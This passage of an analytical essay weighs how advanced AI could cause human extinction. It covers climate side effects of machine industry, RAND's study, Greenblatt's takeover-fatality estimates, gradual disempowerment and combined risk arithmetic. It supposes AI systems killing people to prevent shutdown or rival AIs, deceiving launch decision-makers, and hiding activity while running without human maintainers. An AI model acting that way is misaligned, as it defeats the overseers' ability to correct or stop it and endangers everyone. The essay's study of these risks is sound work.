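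Industry now emits about 15,000 tonnes of this gas a year. If industry grew to 320 times its current size and emissions grew in proportion, it would release 2 billion tonnes in about 400 years. Factories already destroy much of the gas before it escapes, because governments and customers want them to. RAND, an American research organisation, has examined how an AI might alter the climate deliberately. A machine industry could also alter it without intending to, by switching off the equipment that destroys the gas because it had no use for it.

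Ordinary pollution could kill sooner. The World Health Organization attributes about 7 million deaths a year to polluted air, and the human population still grows by about 70 million a year. Multiplying those deaths by 320 gives more than 2 billion a year. Actual deaths would not rise in proportion, since people would move or wear masks and the most vulnerable would die first. But pollution from a machine industry no dirtier than today's could still become a catastrophe if the industry were much bigger and people had no way to complain.

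Killing everyone this way is harder, because a poison would have to reach every inhabited place and stay there at a lethal concentration. Some pollutants travel everywhere, but in tiny doses. For example, researchers have found long-lasting industrial chemicals called PFAS in the rain of Antarctica and the Tibetan plateau. Smoke and most toxic gases fall or wash out of the air within days or weeks. People far from the factories, or behind good filters, would have a chance of surviving.

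### Living in shelters

Some people could survive nearly every change described here by living in sealed buildings. Air conditioning would protect them from a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for as long as the power stayed on. The temperature a few metres underground stays close to the local annual average, so a tunnel in northern Europe would be at about 20 °C even after 10 °C of warming. Growing food under lamps would take at least 10 kilowatts of electricity per person, so a shelter for a thousand people would need about 10 megawatts, which a small nuclear reactor could supply.

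People usually plan bunkers for disasters that end, such as a nuclear winter, and stock them for a few years. Machine industry would keep heating and polluting for as long as it ran, and a bunker would have to support people for that whole time. They would have to make their own pumps, lamps and reactor parts, with a tiny population and perhaps no access to mines. Nobody has built a sealed settlement that supports itself for even a decade. Survivors in a cool place with breathable air, such as a mountain valley, would have much better prospects because they could live by farming, as long as the machines had no use for the valley.

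The time between mass death and extinction could also be short. If 6,400 TW brings 10 °C of warming and 12,000 to 24,000 TW makes the whole surface unliveable, the two levels are only one or two doublings apart. At 2 per cent growth, people would have 30 to 70 years to find a refuge or stop the industry. If the machines doubled their power use every year, people would have a year or two, plus however long the oceans delayed the warming.

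## How the argument enters estimates of extinction risk

Heat, lost farmland and pollution are only some of the ways advanced AI could lead to human extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the possibilities by who intends to kill: a state, an institution such as a company, an individual, the AI itself, or no one.

The separation thesis concerns machines' motives, so it has little to do with killings that people intend. The table applies the thesis to five routes to extinction.

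| Route | What would happen | What different needs do to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Resource seizure | Machines take the land, energy or materials that people live on | Lower it, if machines give up little by leaving Earth alone |
| Side effects | Machine industry makes Earth unliveable without aiming to | Raise it, if machines tolerate damage that people cannot; lower it only if the industry moves away |
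| Threat removal | Machines kill people who might shut them down or build a rival | Leave the motive unchanged, but make some weapons safer for machines to use |
| Human misuse | People use AI to wage war or spread disease | Leave it unchanged |
| Economic displacement | People lose income and influence until they cannot afford to live | Could do either: machines buy no food, but have no stake in farming |

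Two of Critch and Tsimerman's stories show why misuse belongs in a separate row, since neither depends on whether computers need farmland. In one, rival states program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically, and small border violations escalate into a world war. In the other, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen after reserving the vaccine for its staff.

### Killing people to remove a threat

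People can endanger a machine even if they don't compete with it for resources. They could cut off its power, wreck its factories or build a second superintelligence with other goals. Their ability to do these things gives the machine a motive to kill them, regardless of what they need to live.

The motive to prevent people from building a rival AI could be much stronger than the desire for Earth's resources. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' industrial expansion by less than a month. He puts the long-run loss at well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machines estimate a 1 per cent chance that people left free will build a rival that takes half of those resources. The expected loss from leaving people free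 is then 0.5 per cent of the resources, at least five million times the loss from sparing people who posed no threat.

The machine could reduce the danger without killing anyone by seizing the chip factories and watching people closely. If this cut the chance of a rival to one in ten million, the expected loss would fall to one part in 20 million, or 50 billionths, of the machine's resources. A machine that valued human survival at a few billionths of its resources might therefore spare harmless people but kill those who might be a threat. One that valued it at a millionth would spare both groups. Greenblatt likewise thinks very slight concern for people would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover.

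Moving into space would not remove the machines' motive either. People left on Earth with working chip factories could still build a rival AI, and the machines might find them harder to watch from a distance.

The physical difference between humans and machines also affects the choice of weapon. A government that releases a pathogen endangers its own population, which is one reason governments have seldom used biological weapons. Machines that no longer needed human workers could release a pathogen without risk to themselves.

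Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a reply to Greenblatt, links an AI's motive for killing people to environmental damage. He thinks people would be unlikely to wait passively while machine industry boiled the oceans. They would fight, and either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong or it would exterminate them to end the resistance. An AI that had no reason to kill people at first could therefore gain one by polluting the places where they lived.

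Levin probably underestimates how slowly the damage could become visible. People have responded to climate change mostly with negotiations and lawsuits, and some would defend a machine industry that still sold them useful things. But his argument shows that one route in the table can lead to another.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The research organisation RAND published the most detailed study of whether an AI could kill everyone in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for a counterexample. The study gives no probability of extinction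 because they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

The first scenario was nuclear war. The team concluded that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the full report at length, reports that the team considered three ways an AI might cause such a war: governments could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could break into the control systems. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction.

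The team took pandemics more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. He believes someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality. The AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off, after the people who maintained its power stations and computers had died. The report neither establishes that extinction this way is likely nor rules it out.

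The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer expects people to survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. He writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

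Vermeer's figure of 400 million tonnes looks too small. Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas used in electrical equipment, is among the most potent greenhouse gases per tonne. By a rough calculation, 400 million tonnes of it would trap about 9 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by about 7 °C with the climate sensitivity used earlier for waste heat. That would be catastrophic, but people could still live in many cool regions. Even the lower estimate of the warming needed to make the whole surface unliveable would require more than a billion tonnes. A more sensitive climate would reduce that amount, and a large chemical industry could still produce a billion tonnes, so the correction weakens Vermeer's conclusion less than it weakens his figure.

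In all three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. It also reports recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, which suggests that the abilities on RAND's list are developing unevenly.

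### What the study leaves out

RAND's team treated independence from human maintainers as something an attacker would need to complete humanity's extinction. They did not examine a self-sufficient machine industry as a possible cause of extinction. This omission matters most for their claim that, in all three scenarios, extinction would be plausible only if somebody intended it.

For the climate scenario, the reasoning is that anyone making so much gas would have to hide it from human observers. That makes sense while governments can close a factory, but a machine industry that had already escaped human control would have no need to hide it. As noted earlier, such an industry could release dangerous amounts of these gases over several centuries simply by not destroying them. The gases could therefore build up without either the first or the third item on RAND's list.

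A pandemic is most dangerous to isolated communities while it is spreading, but an industry that runs for centuries can still reach an island or a mountain valley long after it starts. The full report does recognise that disasters could combine to cause extinction. A less lethal pathogen might be enough if nuclear strikes followed it, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

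*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the study should have started with how an AI could take control. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone to do so. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. An AI could similarly take control after killing very few people, or none if it used propaganda and hired help. It could then cause extinction by any method, with no time limit.

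One reader answered that RAND had deliberately limited itself to methods capable of killing everyone. That describes the study fairly, but a method that fails against a free population might work against one that could not organise a defence. The Observatory's argument still requires some reason for a machine in control to want people dead. The Dutch survived the occupation as a nation, and a machine that ruled without opposition would have lost much of its motive to remove people as a threat.

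### Competition between states

People could also lose their livelihood even if every machine obeyed the law. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article from November 2023, describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One is run for its inhabitants' pleasure, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second country becomes stronger, might conquer the first and might eventually dispense with its own people.

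The article's author also hopes that people could persuade machines, which need neither oxygen nor organic food, to mine the outer planets. But by the article's own argument, a country that kept its machines off Earth's richest sites would have the same disadvantage as one that spent heavily on its people, at least until space industry became the more productive investment.

The size of the disadvantage depends on how much people receive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy that reinvested everything would grow by 20 per cent a year, and that growth is proportional to the share reinvested. A country that spent half its output on people would grow by 10 per cent a year, and one that spent a tenth would grow by 18 per cent. If they started at the same size, the second would be about eight times as large after 30 years. But if one country spent 1 per cent on people and another spent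 nothing, the one that spent nothing would be only about 5 per cent larger by then. Competition is therefore a much greater threat to a life of luxury for everyone than to a modest pension, provided that what people need stays cheap.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without a hostile AI or any sudden leap in ability. Governments now have to listen to people to some extent because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI took over these roles, governments would have less reason to listen. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, connects this to extinction by arguing that human flourishing takes up a substantial share of the world's resources, which people with no influence might be unable to keep.

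Countries that live on oil are a partial test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that states such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela earn most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work, and so have less incentive to look after them. Its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty goes too far, since Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on public jobs and subsidies for their citizens. But those citizens have little say in government, so their experience is better evidence that people can be disempowered than that they will be left to starve. Even these rulers depend on human soldiers and officials, which an AI-run state might not.

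### Firms that need neither workers nor owners

The ecological economist Salvador Pueyo took the argument further. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, assumes that engineers have already solved the technical problem of giving AI the goals they choose. He then asks what would happen if it emerged in an economy where governments left almost everything to the market. In his account firms grow mainly by reinvesting what they earn, so competition favours those that keep the most. In simplified form:

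retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

A firm can gain by reducing wages and payments to owners. Wages would fall to what people needed to survive and work if they could still compete with machines, and to zero if they couldn't. Payments to owners would also fall, because firms that paid no dividends, or belonged only to other firms, would outgrow the rest. The firms would then produce mostly for one another.

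This last step separates Pueyo's argument from more familiar worries about inequality. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that rich people will use AI to replace workers. Pueyo thinks the rich would also be displaced, because a shareholder who supplied neither work nor decisions would be a parasite on the firm. He notes that parasites in nature survive high death rates by breeding quickly, which people could not do.

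His scenario is deliberately extreme. Shareholders have legal rights, and a firm could not stop serving them unless courts and governments allowed it. Today's firms also need investors when they start out. The equation shows what competition would reward if such constraints disappeared, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason the constraints might weaken.

Pueyo also describes one way the difference in materials could help people. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines need metals that are becoming scarcer. If this scarcity made machines expensive, people might keep some jobs. The advantage would shrink if machines could recycle metals or mine asteroids, although Bardi's doubts about copper in space apply to asteroid mining.

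### How people could be priced out of land

Optimists answer that a machine economy would be so productive that even a tiny share of it would make everyone rich. Pueyo replies that online services could grow enormously while land still limited the supply of food, so even if people's incomes rose, food prices could rise faster.

Machines that don't eat could still price people out of food by making another use of farmland more profitable. A hectare of solar farm that averages 10 watts per square metre produces about 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If each kilowatt-hour brings a profit of 1 cent, an invented figure, the hectare earns nearly $8,800. Planted with grain, it would produce a crop worth roughly $800, enough to feed about 15 people. To outbid the solar farm, those people would each have to pay about $580 a year instead of about $50. If the profit rose to 10 cents, they would each have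 to pay about $5,800, more than five years' income for somebody living on $3 a day.

Solar farms take up little farmland today because there is too little demand for the electricity that more of them would produce. Machines that could always use more computing would create that demand. They would also raise the price of the energy that people use to make fertiliser, pump water and heat their homes. Landowners could become rich by leasing their land for as long as courts upheld their title, but most people own no farmland and would have to pay the higher prices.

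Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which this process runs to its end without murderous intent. Robots gain legal rights and become the main buyers and sellers in the economy. In one region after another, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and factories release pollution that harms only people. Some people rebel, and machines kill them as pests. Most of the others starve within a few years after farming ends worldwide.

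The story is the clearest case of different needs raising the risk of displacement. Machines that ate wheat would drive up its price, but they would keep the farms running and might pay people to work on them. The risk falls only if building in deserts or space is more profitable for the machines than building on farmland.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the researcher Matthew Barnett's estimates of a 33 per cent chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 67 per cent chance that they do so within a century. The estimates depend on guesses about how quickly AI labour would outgrow the supply of factories and land. They are also not estimates of mass death, because people can live without wages if others support them, as pensioners and children already do.

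Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, explains why such support might fail. She argues that AI capable of replacing people at work would probably also be better at investing, persuasion and political strategy. People would then lose every ordinary means of getting resources at once, and would depend on whether the machines cared about them. Grace accepts that unemployment and extinction could each happen without the other, since machines that cared in the right way could support an unemployed humanity, and a superintelligence could kill people who still had jobs.

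Gradual displacement would also have to continue long enough to cause extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But neglecting people could halt that progress if machines still relied on human workers.

### Estimates that combine extinction with disempowerment

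Many published estimates of AI risk cannot be used to judge how much the separation thesis matters, because they count disempowerment and extinction together. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits his argument into six premises. One is that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the last is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He uses that term, roughly, for an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilisation, so an event could qualify even if everyone survived it.

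Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, a figure he later raised to more than 10 per cent. If machines took control and then left for space, this would count as a catastrophe in his estimate unless the future they created was good. The separation thesis could therefore be completely right about human survival and barely change his estimate. The philosopher Adam Bales, whom Thorstad discusses, objects that some forms of disempowerment would fall well short of catastrophe.

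Surveys also group extinction with outcomes that people would survive. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" above 10 per cent. A researcher who expected people to live comfortably under machine rule could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, takes over and has the wrong goals. If nobody can correct those goals, the outcome it gives is also extinction or "at least" permanent disempowerment.

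### How likely extinction is after a takeover

In his notes, Greenblatt guesses that if AI with goals its developers did not intend seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Industrial expansion accounts for most of his estimate of extinction risk, at 15 per cent. He assumes that powerful machines with no motive to keep people alive would kill them all, usually as a by-product of growth. But he thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the machines would have at least a small motive to spare people, from their own preferences or from a trade with others who cared. Even then, he sees about a one-in-five chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the machines were too impatient to accept even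 a month's delay or were racing one another. He adds about 4 per cent for machines that actively want to kill or transform people and 5 per cent for deaths in the takeover itself.

If the three risks are independent, they combine to about 22.5 per cent, slightly below his rounded total. If the separation thesis removed all the risk from industrial expansion, about 9 per cent would remain. But his industrial expansion category includes both damage such as boiling oceans and the deliberate use of Earth's materials. AI hardware's different needs reduce only the risk from deliberate use, unless the industry moves away.

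One reader of Greenblatt's post thought there was at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the machines would care even a little about humans. On Greenblatt's assumptions, that would make extinction the usual result of a takeover. MIRI is also at the high end of the range, stating that it expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Levin expects either few people or nearly everyone to die. He compares catastrophes to airline accidents, which seldom kill about half the passengers. One reason is that defences such as hospitals and armies limit deaths until they fail, and deaths then rise suddenly. Another is that machines could change the planet in many ways that electronics would survive and people would not. He gives a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives, kept as if in a zoo. He gives an 8 per cent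 chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent do.

He says this amounts to about 89 per cent expected deaths if AI takes over. That figure assumes that every takeover kills more than 1 per cent of people. It averages only the 37 per cent of cases with that many deaths, and nearly everyone dies in 29 of those 37 while about half die in the other 8. Any takeovers among the remaining 63 per cent in which no one dies would lower the average. The separation thesis predicts such takeovers, so his figure cannot be used against it.

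Forecasters have given lower overall risks. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports median estimates from experts and from superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The experts gave a 12 per cent chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity over a five-year period, and a 3 per cent chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave 2 per cent for such a disaster and 0.4 per cent for extinction. Dividing each group's second figure by its first suggests that between a fifth and a quarter of such disasters would end in extinction. This is only approximate, because the medians come from separate questions, and a disaster on that scale need not involve a takeover.

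### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-sufficient machines have escaped human control. There is a 40 per cent risk that they cause extinction by seizing resources and an independent 20 per cent risk that they do so to remove a threat. People survive only if they escape both:

total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.52

If machines' different needs halve the risk from resource seizure, the total risk falls from 52 to 36 per cent. If they eliminate it, the 20 per cent risk from threat removal remains, because that risk does not depend on what machines need. In both cases the total falls by less than the seizure risk does, since some of the people who escape one danger die from the other.

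The result changes if side effects are included. The next table starts with a 10 per cent risk from them.

| Effect of different needs | Resource seizure | Threat removal | Side effects | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% | 57% |
| Seizure risk halved | 20% | 20% | 10% | 42% |
| Seizure risk halved, side effects tripled | 20% | 20% | 30% | 55% |
| Seizure risk eliminated, side effects five times as likely | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% |

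If different needs halve the risk of seizure, they make people safer overall only if the risk from side effects stays below 32.5 per cent. If they eliminate the risk of seizure, the limit is 46 per cent. Someone could therefore accept all of the separation thesis's claims about motives and still conclude that different needs make extinction more likely.

The assumption that these risks are independent is doubtful. Machines that cared about people would be less likely to harm them by any route, so the risks would tend to rise and fall together. If every case of threat removal was also a case of resource seizure, their combined risk would be 40 per cent instead of 52. Levin's argument about resistance links the risks in another way. If the pollution in the table's third case led people to fight back, and this raised the threat-removal risk from 20 to 30 per cent, the total would be 61 per cent,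 higher than if machines and people had needed the same things.
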